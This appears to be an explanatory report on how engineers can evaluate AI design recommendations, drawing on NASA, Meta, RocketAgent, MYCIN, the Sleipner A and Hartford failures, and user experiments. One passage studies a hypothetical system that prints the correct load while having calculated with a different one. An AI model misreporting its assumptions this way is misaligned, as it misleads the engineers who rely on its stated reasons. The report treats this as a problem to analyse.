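# Explaining AI engineering recommendations to the engineers who must adopt them

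## What is an AI engineering recommendation, and what counts as its rationale?

An AI engineering recommendation is a design or decision that an AI system proposes and an engineer must then accept, change, test or reject. It may be the shape of a bracket, the proportions of a concrete mix, the dimensions of a rocket engine or the route of a vehicle. Engineers have for decades used computers to search for good designs, but the software now does far more of the work before a person looks at the result, and the person can often follow little of that work. The engineer is still responsible for the design, and so needs reasons that a colleague or client could examine.

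### The systems that make recommendations

Recommendations come from optimisers, from surrogate models and from language models, and quite often from a combination of them.

An optimiser searches a space of possible designs for the one that scores best on a stated objective within stated limits. Traditionally, the engineer supplies a shape and the software refines it. In generative design, as Create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength* explains, the engineer states objectives and constraints instead of a starting shape, and the software produces the form. Ryan McClelland, a research engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, makes one-off spacecraft parts this way with commercial software. In the procedure NASA described in 2023, a designer draws the surfaces where the part meets the spacecraft or instrument, adds the bolts, and blocks out regions that must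 stay empty, such as the path of a laser beam or room for a technician's hands. The software then designs the connecting structure in as little as an hour or two.

The engineer receives a three-dimensional model of a part, often with a bone-like shape. In *Evolved Structures*, McClelland (2024) compared the software's designs with those of two human experts for a bracket on EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope. The experts took two days and the software about an hour, and the software's brackets were stiffer, stronger and easier to manufacture. The comparison covers only one bracket and comes from the person who developed the method. McClelland also concedes that the algorithm on its own sometimes makes structures too thin, so engineers inspect the parts and run them through NASA's standard stress-analysis software.

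A surrogate model is a fast learned approximation of a slow engineering simulation. It learns from a limited number of simulation runs and then predicts, almost at once, what the simulation would return for a new design. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out the price of this speed: the approximation obscures how the inputs drive the physical response. (In research on explainable AI the same word can mean a simplified copy of a complicated model, built so that people can read it. Here it always means the stand-in for a simulation.)

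BOxCrete, which Meta released in March 2026, applies the idea to concrete. It stands in for a laboratory test rather than a simulation, again to save time, since measuring 28-day strength takes 28 days. *BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to each prediction, trained on 533 strength measurements from 123 mortar and concrete mixes. On concrete mixes outside the training data, its predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in measured strength. An optimiser uses the predictions to suggest mixes that combine strength with low carbon emissions, the laboratory casts and crushes them, and the results are added to the training data. The engineer gets a recipe, a predicted strength curve with an uncertainty band, and a carbon figure. According to Meta's *AI for American-Produced Cement and Concrete*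 (2026), a mix from this process was used in part of a data-centre slab in Rosemount, Minnesota, and reached full structural strength 43% faster than the original formula. The requirements for laboratory validation, field trials, engineering sign-off and code compliance did not change.

A language-model assistant answers a request with text, code or a file of numbers. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Anthropic's model Claude plan two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars, as NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes. The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the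 rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Unlike an assistant, an agent plans a series of steps, runs engineering software, reads the output and decides what to do next. *RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that designs small liquid-fuelled thrust chambers, the part of a rocket engine where the propellants burn and accelerate, and tests it on a chamber with 500 newtons of thrust. The agent calls a performance calculator, an optimiser for the cooling channels and a surrogate model, trained on 549 flow simulations, for the injectors that spray in the propellants. It then passes the surviving designs to full simulations of flow, combustion and stress. In a separate test of the injector module, seven searches ran the surrogate 113,120 times, and only 140 of the resulting designs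 went on to a full simulation. A single recommendation may therefore depend on an optimiser, a surrogate and a language model, and a question about its reasons may need a different answer for each.

### What the engineer can do with a recommendation

Much of the work of reviewing a recommendation is testing or changing it, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. BOxCrete's users test a recommended mix by casting it and breaking it. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the rover drivers changed Claude's route using photographs taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen. The photographs showed more clearly the sand ripples on either side of a narrow passage, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. According to JPL, the AI worked from the same imagery as human planners, which is hard to reconcile with this detail. The discrepancy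 matters to a reviewer because the correction depended on knowing which images the plan had left out.

Sometimes the engineer changes the problem. RocketAgent began at the mixture of oxygen and kerosene that gives the most thrust for a given flow of propellant. It evaluated 74 cooling layouts at that mixture, and none met every limit. The search was bounded, so, as He and colleagues note, this does not prove that no feasible layout exists. An engineer had authorised a fuel-richer mixture in case this happened, and 8 of 70 layouts were feasible at that mixture. The final selection also needed a person's approval. If the agent had reported only the final mixture, a reader could not have known that it replaced the best-performing one, or who had permitted the change.

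### Rationale, explanation and justification

The standard definition of design rationale is older than any of these systems. *Design rationale systems* (Lee, 1997) defines it as the reasons behind a design decision, the justification for it, the alternatives considered, the trade-offs evaluated and the argumentation that led to the decision. Researchers have devised several notations for recording rationale, but in practice many engineers write it up in a report after the design is finished.

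RocketAgent's choice of cooling layout is an example of a recommendation with its rationale. The chosen layout loses 0.221 megapascals of coolant pressure and keeps the hottest point of the wall at about 725 kelvin. The alternative kept the wall cooler but lost much more pressure. He and colleagues preferred the chosen layout because it avoids that larger loss and still keeps substantial thermal and structural margin. The evidence includes a calculated safety factor of at least 1.80. The injector has four elements rather than five because oxygen flow in the five-element layout was too uneven. Flow varied by 5.08% between elements, and the worst element was 6.51% off the average, when the limit for each measure was 5%. An engineer who reads only "four elements" does not learn that the five-element layout missed one of its limits by just 0.08 percentage points.

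Lee had human designers in mind. When a person reasons her way to a design, the arguments that led her to it can also show that it is good. An AI system arrives at its output through a search procedure or the arithmetic of a neural network, and an account of that process may have little to do with whether a proposed beam will hold. In this report, a *model explanation* is an account of why the AI system produced its output, and a *justification* is an account of why the proposed design meets its requirements, whatever process produced it.

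A circuit in Google's AI chips shows the difference between a justification and a model explanation. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, proposed a rewrite of an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication that removed unnecessary bits. The proposal had to pass verification that the modified circuit still worked correctly (Google DeepMind, 2025). That check is a justification, at least on the point of correctness, and it would be equally strong if the circuit had come from a junior designer or an accident. It doesn't explain why AlphaEvolve tried this change and not another. A model explanation would, but it wouldn't make the hardware team any surer that the circuit multiplies correctly. The check matters even more when engineers can't rely on intuition. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on an AlphaEvolve circuit that was "so counterintuitive yet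 efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of chips.

A recommendation can also fail even when the explanation of the model's output is accurate. Suppose a concrete model recommends a slag-rich mix because slag-rich mixes in its training data were strong. That explanation may be accurate, but the mix could still fail on site because, as Meta's engineers note, a mix that works with one cement may fail entirely with another.

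A justification can also be thin, showing only that a design performs well. An algorithm at the University of Southern California has found chip geometries that perform well, but USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) quotes their designer, Chenna, as having no explanation for why they work. Kaushik Sengupta, who led a Princeton project that used deep learning to design wireless chips, says of such designs in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." The engineers cannot say which features of these designs matter, so they have little basis for predicting the effect of a small change.

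Language models add a complication because they will give fluent reasons whenever someone asks. *Plausibility* is how convincing a stated reason seems to its reader. *Faithfulness* is how closely the reason matches what produced the output. A reason can easily have one without the other. Designs can also be plausible but wrong. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models often produce schemes that read coherently but break the laws of mechanics or the limits in building codes. On its 44 test cases, language-model agents working without feedback met the code 56.8% of the time. When a structural solver and a code checker fed each violation back for repair, the figure rose to 98.6%. Work that looks finished can also be incomplete. On *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark of structural-engineering tasks,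 agents with only generic tools produced an acceptable structural model in 87.0% of outcomes but completed the whole job in 22.0%.

The remaining terms describe how the engineer responds to a recommendation. *Overreliance* is following a recommendation that is wrong, such as sending a too-thin bracket to the workshop because the software drew it. *Underreliance* is ignoring one that is right, such as throwing out a sound bracket because it looks like a bone. *Appropriate reliance* is following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. This requires telling good recommendations from bad ones, so an engineer can't achieve it by trusting the tool more, or less, across the board.

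### A beam, and a one-line answer

A small design problem will serve as the running example. A cantilever is a beam with one end fixed in a wall and the other end free, like a diving board. An engineer needs one to carry a load at its free end and gives an AI tool this specification:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Length | 1 m |
| Load at the tip | 1,000 N (roughly the weight of a 100 kg person) |
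| Sinking of the tip | at most 5 mm |
| Stress | at most 100 MPa |
| Cross-section | solid square |
| Self-weight | ignored |
| Aluminium | stiffness 70 GPa, density 2,700 kg/m³ |
| Steel | stiffness 210 GPa, density 7,850 kg/m³ |

The 5 mm limit is the length divided by 200, the same ratio Luo and colleagues' code checker applies to cantilevers. The AI's full answer is "aluminium, 58.1 mm side, 9.13 kg".

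An engineer could redo this design by hand in a few minutes, which is the attraction of the example, since a reader can check every claim about it. Nobody can do the same for a thrust chamber. From the line alone, though, the engineer cannot tell:

- What the tool was trying to achieve. The specification sets limits and names no goal. The mass in the answer hints at a search for the lightest bar, but the cheapest or the slimmest could be a different one.
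- What became of steel. The tool may have tried it and found it slightly worse, or much worse, or never tried it.
- Which limit fixed the size, the sinking of the tip or the stress, and how much room remains under the other.
- Whether 58.1 mm is the exact result. An aluminium bar with that side weighs 9.11 kg, so the stated 9.13 kg belongs to a side nearer 58.14 mm and someone or something has rounded down. Whether the rounded bar still meets every limit is a further question.
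- Where the figures came from. A textbook formula, a surrogate model and a language model's memory of similar problems could all yield this line, and they deserve different amounts of trust.
- Whether the tool kept to the specification. It might have added a safety factor of its own, or counted the bar's weight of about 90 N after all.
- How confident to be in the answer, and whether anything has checked it.
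- What would happen if the load rose to 1,200 N: a slightly thicker bar, or a different material altogether.

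## What does an engineer lose when the reasons are missing?

Without the reasons, an engineer can't check whether the one-line answer for the beam is correct, or do anything with it except build the beam exactly as specified. The answer may well be correct, and if it is, an engineer who builds that beam has lost nothing by not knowing the reasons.

A design is right only under certain assumptions about its loads, materials and use. The engineer knows things about the site and the client that the tool was never given, but she can check the tool's assumptions against them only if she can see those assumptions. Suppose the real load on the beam is 1,200 N. The recommended bar then sinks by about 6 mm, which exceeds the 5 mm limit. If the recommendation had included the words "load of 1,000 N, applied gently at the tip", a colleague who knew what the beam was for could have caught the mistake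 in seconds. He might also have pointed out that people will jump on the beam, so the load won't be applied gently.

Changing a design carries a similar risk. Suppose the bar has to fit a 50 mm slot. The engineer trims it, checks the stress and finds 48 MPa, less than half the limit. But the tip now sinks by 9.1 mm, which is too far. She checked the wrong limit because she couldn't tell from the answer which one had set the size.

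Without the reasons, an engineer can still accept the recommendation because the tool is usually right, reject it because it looks odd, or redo the work herself. For anything much harder than a beam, redoing the work would cancel most of the tool's benefit.

### A rule without its reason

The classic analysis of this problem comes from medicine. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics by applying if-then rules that its builders had written with medical experts. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that the rule puzzled him because, although the words were all familiar, they didn't show why it was correct.

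In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey explains the reasoning behind a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which doctors consider an unacceptable side effect. The rule itself leaves out these steps. Suppose a child has a dangerous infection that tetracycline would treat. A doctor who knows that the rule protects teeth can decide that the child's life matters more and break it. Without that reason, the doctor can't tell whether the drug would stain the child's teeth or do something fatal, such as stop the heart.

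When a MYCIN user typed WHY, the program printed the rule it was applying and the goal that the rule served. This was a faithful model explanation, since the program worked by those rules. But it could not give a justification for the rules, because nobody had put one in.

The missing reasons also made the rules hard to change. Another MYCIN rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic, and it pointed to certain bacteria as the cause of meningitis. The age limit has no medical purpose. The rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics, and the limit stops the program from asking whether they are. It looks like the age limit in the earlier rule, but lowering 17 to 15 would produce a few odd questions, while lowering eight to six would blacken some children's teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a rule that recommends two antibiotics together without mentioning that each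 strengthens the other against a serious infection. Someone who cut the prescription to one drug would lose that effect without knowing it had existed. When Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN's rules in a new system, they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the clauses were for.

Reasons also help when conditions change. Fungal meningitis once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the inland valley where the fungus lives. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. MYCIN's rules did not cover this case, but Clancey points out that a human expert could make sense of it, because the disease still spread by contact with the organism and only the route was new.

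The MYCIN case has limits as evidence. Clancey concedes that the program performed well without any of this background knowledge, and doctors who followed the same rules often could not justify them. Ten years later, Clancey also no longer believed that a justification proves a rule correct. People can produce any number of rationalisations for and against a rule, and Clancey preferred to call these design rationale, useful mainly for improving the model over time.

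### What a stated assumption is worth

A made-up example shows how much a single reason can add. A system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The other 20 are all wrong because the system assumed the wrong load. An engineer who sees only the designs and accepts them all is right 80% of the time. If she becomes more suspicious and rejects 22 at random, about 62 of the remaining 78 are right, which is still about 80%.

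Now the system states the load it assumed, and the engineer compares it with what she knows about the job. She catches 90% of the wrong loads and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones, so she rejects 18 of the 20 bad designs and 4 of the 80 good ones. Of the 78 designs she accepts, 76 are good, or 97.4%.

This depends on the system stating the load it used. Suppose instead that the system always prints the correct load from the specification, whatever load it used in the calculation. The printed load looks plausible, but in 20 cases it is not the one the system used. The engineer checks it, finds nothing wrong, and rejects only the 5 designs she would have queried anyway. She accepts the other 95, of which 76 are right.

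| What the engineer does | Accepted | Right among those accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Rejects 22 at random | 78 | about 62 | 80% |
| Checks the load the system really used | 78 | 76 | 97.4% |
| Checks a correct load that the system did not always use | 95 | 76 | 80% |

She has lost the whole gain and discarded four good designs. She is also worse off because she may now believe that 97% of the designs she accepts are right, a harm the table does not show.

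The example favors explanations because every error comes from the one assumption that the system states. If only half of the errors came from the load, the same check would raise the share of right designs to about 88%. The share would be the same if all the errors came from the load but the system misreported it in half of those cases.

Checking also costs money. Let *W* be the cost of building a wrong design, *R* the cost of replacing a rejected design, and *C* the cost of one check. Accepting everything costs 20*W*. Checking costs 2*W* + 22*R* + 100*C*, so it is cheaper when 18*W* is greater than 22*R* + 100*C*. Checking would almost certainly save money on an offshore platform, but it might not on a plastic prototype. The next section covers experiments that measure how well real engineers catch bad suggestions.

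False reasons do not always cause trouble. For a long time, medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because the bacteria eat the glucose. According to Clancey, research has discredited this explanation, but the sign is still useful and the explanation helps students remember it. The explanation becomes dangerous when someone uses it to reason about a new case.

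### Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger while the contractor was lowering it in the water so the deck could be floated over the top. People on board heard a loud bang, water poured into one of the shafts, and the structure went down within 18 minutes. All 22 people got off. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

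The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells. Small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open to the sea, so their walls had to hold back the water. One of these walls failed under the pressure of about 65 metres of water. With the proper safety margin, it should have held up to 105 metres.

The engineers had calculated the forces by finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks and works out the forces in each. Statoil, the platform's operator, investigated the accident. It found that the calculated shear forces, which push one part of the wall sideways past the next, were only 53% of the correct values where the wall failed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). The builder's inquiry reached the same main conclusion, and Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*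 (2018) adds that full-scale tests on eight sections confirmed it. According to Collins and colleagues, the engineers also used a formula from the Norwegian concrete code that overestimated the wall's strength and predicted that it would fail under 120 metres of water.

The software picked out critical places for the engineers to check by hand. Because it had the load too low and the strength too high, it left the tricell walls off the list. The engineers did check some results, but the software had used the faulty numbers to choose which ones, so the checks missed both errors.

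The computer analysis for Sleipner A received some checking, although engineers often cite it as a case of results that nobody checked. Statoil found that the design team had made few independent evaluations of the analysis. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), whose author is not an engineer and drew on interviews and internal reports, shows that an outside reviewer had questioned the long, narrow blocks in the computer model. Consultants then examined the distorted blocks and asked for changes to some, but accepted those in the tricells. An earlier platform had used similar blocks elsewhere without trouble.

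Wackers also describes a change with an effect nobody noticed. The tricell walls were too long for their thickness, so the team filled in the sharp corners to shorten them, which colleagues thought was a smart solution. This also reduced the number of blocks across each wall in the computer model from six to four. The engineers learned only after the accident that six was the right number. If a note had explained why the model had six blocks there, someone might have stopped to check.

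The reason for at least one design decision was lost. On the earlier Gullfaks platforms, the tricells had closed tops and pipework that let the crew control the water pressure inside. On Sleipner A, each top had an open hole. None of the engineers Wackers interviewed could give the main reason for the hole, and several did not remember it at all. They had joined after the decision and were speaking years later, so someone may once have had a good reason. But no one who worked on the later stages could have judged whether that reason still held.

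Sleipner A supports the claim that a wrong assumption can survive a formal review and that a separate line of reasoning can expose it. Collins and colleagues argue that engineers can always obtain most of the important design figures by fairly simple hand calculation. The replacement platform supports their argument, since engineers designed all of it by hand before the corrected computer results arrived. Wackers, however, thinks the original error looks obvious only to people who know the outcome.

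The case does not show that missing explanations caused the loss. The methods were not secret, and the team could have examined any part of the model. One of the two errors came from the official code, so the engineers had a good reason to believe something false. Statoil also concluded that calculating the forces correctly would not have been enough, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

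### The Hartford roof

On 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow. Nobody was hurt, but 5,000 basketball fans had left only a few hours earlier. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) traces the failure to the design of the roof, a lattice of steel bars measuring about 91 by 110 metres. The engineers had departed from standard practice in several ways to save money, and they relied on an advanced computer analysis to show that the result was safe.

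A long bar under compression tends to buckle sideways unless something braces it. The design called for braces every 4.57 metres along the top bars, but the outer bars in the finished roof had them only every 9.14 metres. Doubling the unbraced length of a slender bar cuts its buckling load to about a quarter. The computer model left out the secondary bars meant to provide the bracing, and it applied the weight of the roof only at the main joints. Investigators hired by the city found some of the outer bars overloaded by 852% and concluded that a fuller model would have revealed the problem.

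This case is closer to the made-up example than Sleipner A is. "The top bars have a brace at their midpoint" is a single statement that anyone on the site could have checked against the steel. A second opinion might also have provided that check, but the city did not ask for the outside review it usually required on large projects.

The engineers also had a warning that needed no explanation when the frame, once in position, sagged twice as far as the computer had predicted. They replied that such differences between theory and practice were to be expected. Hartford is therefore an example of ignoring a test at least as much as of missing reasons, and a written rationale would not have helped people who were prepared to dismiss a measurement. The cause of the collapse is also not entirely settled. A second firm agreed that the design was badly wrong but thought the bars had twisted rather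 than bent, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a weld.

Both accidents involved conventional software that engineers had set up themselves, and both are famous because they ended badly. Nobody has counted the times engineers accepted computer results just as readily and the results turned out fine. The cases show how an unexamined assumption can cause a failure, but not how often this happens.

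The problem may grow as optimisation improves. Martin and Delatte quote the engineer Henry Petroski, who warned in 1985 that computers let designers make every part as light as the rules allow. Older structures had spare strength, which absorbed mistakes, because engineers could not calculate them so precisely. The outer walls of Sleipner A's cells were 490 millimetres thick, where an earlier generation might have rounded up to 500. An AI tool that searches for the lightest design also removes spare material, so it leaves less margin for a wrong assumption.

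### Is proven reliability enough?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued against demanding explanations from medical AI, because much of medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. His example was aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Lithium has stabilized patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. On this view, if doctors accept such treatments because careful trials support them, they should accept an accurate AI system on the same terms.

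London also argues that explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and much surrounding tissue, because a convincing theory of how cancer spreads implied that taking more tissue would keep the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false, but patients had already suffered because of it. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice", and wants regulators to approve each system for the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable.

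The made-up example can also support this view if the system is right 99% of the time and the engineer is as good at checking loads as before. In 1,000 recommendations, she catches 9 of the 10 bad designs but rejects about 50 good ones. The better the system, the more good designs a fallible reviewer rejects for each error she finds. Unless errors are very serious, she might do better to accept the recommendations unchecked.

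Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton had their unexplained wireless chips made and measured, and the circuits worked. An engineer who refused to use such a chip until someone could explain its shape would give up performance just to have an explanation.

London's argument is weaker for engineering than for medicine, though. The 2019 article itself contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand causes well enough to justify their decisions from theory. An engineer who asks why a beam is 58 mm thick can get a complete answer, while a doctor who asks why lithium works may not get one from anyone. When good reasons are available and easy to provide, it makes little sense to do without them. The argument applies better to problems such as concrete mixes, where theory is weaker and engineers have always relied on breaking samples to test them.

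A good record may not cover the user's case. London discusses a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and most of them survived. The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual treatment, but using it to decide who needed treatment would have been disastrous. London concludes that the model needed a clear statement of the task for which it was valid, rather than an explanation of how it worked. That is fair, but such a statement is itself part of a rationale. Somebody has to state the assumptions behind the data, about the patients or the load, before a user can tell whether her own case falls inside the tested range.

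*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against unexplained medical AI in general.

### When a test can replace a reason

The wireless chips are well suited to testing. Engineers can measure the property they care about across the chip's operating frequencies before anyone depends on it, and they can make many copies of a design that passes. A failed prototype costs money but injures nobody. Under these conditions, a measurement is better evidence than an explanation because it also reveals errors missing from the explanation. The kind of verification that Google DeepMind's arithmetic circuit had to pass is even stronger evidence.

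Large structures are different because there is often only one of each. For Sleipner A, the first full test of the walls was the operation that destroyed them. By Wackers's count, the builder, Norwegian Contractors, had built eleven earlier platforms of the same type, and none had sunk. But that record doesn't rule out a high failure rate. If each platform had a 24% chance of failing, a run of eleven without a failure would still happen about one time in twenty. It takes about 3,000 uses without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that a method fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

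Those figures are also valid only if every use is alike. Sleipner A was the first platform in the series for which the company ran the main force analysis itself, and the company used a different program from the one used for the earlier platforms. The record was therefore based partly on a method that the team had stopped using. Without knowing why the old method worked, nobody could say how much of the record applied to Sleipner A.

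Rare conditions cause similar trouble. The Hartford roof stood for five years, and each winter must have looked like further proof that it was safe. Then the heaviest storm since it was built brought it down. An engineer can learn little from a test about loads it did not include, so for those she needs a theory of how the structure behaves. The same is true after a modification. Measuring a chip shows only that it works in the form measured, so if a designer who doesn't understand the layout moves one piece of metal, she has to measure the chip again.

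The beam would be easy to test. The engineer could hang a 1,000 N load from the end of the finished bar and measure how far the tip sinks. If it sinks less than 5 mm, she doesn't need the tool's reasons to know that this bar meets the limit under that load, regardless of what the law may require her to keep on file. She would need the reasons if the client then asked for a hole through the bar next to the wall.

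## What happens when engineers receive suggestions without reasons?

An engineer who receives an answer without reasons, such as "aluminium, 58.1 mm side", still has to decide whether to use it. Researchers have put engineering students in a similar position in several experiments. The students rejected most of the software's bad suggestions but also many good ones, and in one experiment they usually followed it even when its suggestion was arbitrary. Almost none of the participants were practising engineers, and the AI was often simulated.

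### Choosing between jet engine brackets

In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of brackets that support a jet engine while crews handle it. Most were students, and all had taken at least one course in structural or solid mechanics. The brackets were entries in General Electric's public design challenge.

Each participant chose between two brackets 30 times. The screen showed both shapes, how they deformed under load, and a graph of their mass and maximum displacement (the furthest any part of the bracket moved). It also showed which bracket a model suggested, without a reason. Participants knew the model could be wrong. In this first version, 33 people weighed mass against displacement. A later version with 57 other people added a third objective, the time needed to print the bracket in metal. About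 half of those 57 also saw an example meant to explain the suggestion.

The researchers ranked all 381 brackets in the collection and based the suggestions on that ranking, not on a real model. In 15 of the 30 trials they suggested the better bracket, and in 6 the worse one. In the other 9 the two brackets had the same rank, so the suggestion was arbitrary. Excluding those ties, the suggestions were right 71% of the time.

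The ranking method, non-dominated sorting, needs some explanation because it decided which answers counted as correct. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front. Moving from one of these to any other design in the collection can improve one objective only by making another worse. The sort gives the front rank 1, removes it, finds the new front among the remaining designs, and continues until every design has a rank. Here is the result for six made-up brackets:

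| Bracket | Mass (kg) | Displacement (mm) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 3 |

C dominates E because it is both lighter and stiffer. A outranks F even though A moves twice as far under load, and A has rank 1 only because no other bracket is as light. An engineer who cared mainly about stiffness would choose F over A, and her choice would count as wrong under the sort. Nandy and colleagues used pairs at least four ranks apart, which should make such cases rarer, but in some of their trials the higher-ranked bracket was still the more flexible one.

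The results, all medians across participants, were as follows:

| | Two objectives | Three objectives | Three objectives and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the suggestion when one bracket was better | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| Chose the better bracket | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Chose the better bracket after a right suggestion | 73% | 76% | 73% |
| Chose the better bracket after a wrong suggestion | 83% | 67% | 83% |
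| Followed an arbitrary suggestion | 78% | 45% | 44% |

With two objectives, the typical participant rejected 4 of the 15 good suggestions (27%) and 5 of the 6 bad ones (83%). The made-up engineer in the previous section, who could compare a stated load with what she knew about the job, rejected 5% of the good designs and 90% of the bad ones. The bracket participants were nearly as good at catching bad suggestions, but they rejected many more of the good ones.

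Nandy and colleagues describe this as underuse of the advice, because someone who always chose the better bracket would have agreed with the model 71% of the time. That comparison makes the participants look more resistant than they may have been. Someone who picked the better bracket 76% of the time without seeing the suggestions would still agree with the model in about 61% of these trials, because she would agree 76% of the time when it was right and 24% when it was wrong. The observed 57% and 62% are close to that, so the participants may have largely ignored the suggestions when they could form a view of their own. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the advice helped or hurt.

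Participants judged the model's general reliability well. It suggested the better design in 15 of the 21 trials, and the median estimate afterwards was 70% in both groups without the example. But they could not reliably tell which suggestions were wrong. The typical participant was right in 16 trials, one more than if they had followed every suggestion.

### Arbitrary suggestions

When the two brackets had the same rank, participants should have agreed with the model about 50% of the time. But with two objectives, the typical participant followed its suggestion in 7 of the 9 trials.

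In a sense this did no harm, and it wasn't overreliance as defined earlier, because neither bracket was worse. But brackets with the same rank can be very different, like A and C in the example. Choosing between a light, flexible bracket and a heavy, stiff one means deciding what matters most for the job, and the model had no information about that. Participants followed the suggestion most often when the two brackets differed widely, and only about half followed it when the brackets were nearly identical. People seem to have used the suggestion to settle trade-offs they found difficult, where an engineer's knowledge of the job should have mattered most.

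The effect disappeared with three objectives. Many participants in that version said they had considered the objectives in a fixed order, which gave them their own way to decide. But the extra objective may not be the cause, because the two versions ran more than two years apart, with different people and different pairs of brackets. When Nandy and colleagues repeated the analysis with a looser definition of a tie, the two-objective result remained, but the three-objective result depended on how loose the definition was.

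### Good reasons to disagree

Participants' accounts of their choices suggest that some of the "errors" were sensible engineering. The sort treated all objectives as equally important, and the instructions gave no order of priority. Some participants put strength first because the bracket was for an aircraft. Others looked at how stress was distributed through the part, which the ranking did not include. One of the most accurate participants said that a clearer brief would have set a limit on deflection and then asked for the lightest bracket within it. The beam specification sets limits this way, and every design must meet them.

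Other choices were mistakes. Some participants guessed the printing time from the bracket's shape even though the graph gave an estimate. Participants rejected 27% of good suggestions, but Nandy and colleagues did not measure how much of this disagreement was reasonable, so 27% is an upper limit on underreliance in that experiment.

If the screen had shown a one-line reason, such as "counts mass and displacement equally, with no minimum stiffness", a participant might have seen that she disagreed with the model's priorities and not with its calculations. Nandy and colleagues did not test this kind of statement.

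The example-based explanation tested was a third bracket, with its own performance graph, that the model would also have suggested. It had no detectable effect on participants' choices. When asked whether the examples helped explain the suggestions, 15 participants said yes and 14 said no. One worked out from the examples that the model treated all the factors equally, but still scored lower than others, probably because he or she kept to different priorities. Another saw little connection between the examples and the brackets offered.

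This is weak evidence about reasons in general. The example was another bracket of the same rank, chosen without regard to its shape or mass, and it didn't show which objective was decisive. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The next section covers experiments outside engineering that tried fuller explanations.

### Choosing drones from pictures and numbers

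Performance figures are part of a justification, though not a full rationale. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) tested how well people choose drones when given performance figures, pictures or both. Their 156 participants were students at an American university: 127 from an engineering design course and 29 drone pilots or hobbyists. Unlike the bracket suggestions, the drones really came from a generative AI system, and a physics simulator supplied their performance figures.

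Each participant chose the best drone for three jobs, from sets of 2, 8 and 16 candidates. For every set, they chose once from interactive 3D pictures, once from tables and charts of performance data, and once with both. The researchers scored the drones by how close each came to an ideal combination of hover time, lift and cost. The share of people who picked the top-scoring drone was:

| Candidates | Picture only | Data only | Picture and data | Random guess |
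|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 97% | 64% | 50% |
| 8 | 1% | 48% | 30% | 13% |
| 16 | 1% | 41% | 24% | 6% |

(The published percentages imply 160 respondents, not 156, but the differences are far too large for that to matter.)

People who saw only pictures did much worse than chance. They preferred drones with a symmetrical layout and all the propellers level with the body, but the top-scoring drones looked different. Adding the picture to the data also lowered accuracy. In the two-drone problem, the better drone could hover longer (429 seconds against 212), lift more (50 kg against 27) and cost less ($657 against $845), but its propellers sat at a different level from its body. Of the 155 people who chose it from the data, 55 switched to the conventional drone when they could also see the picture.

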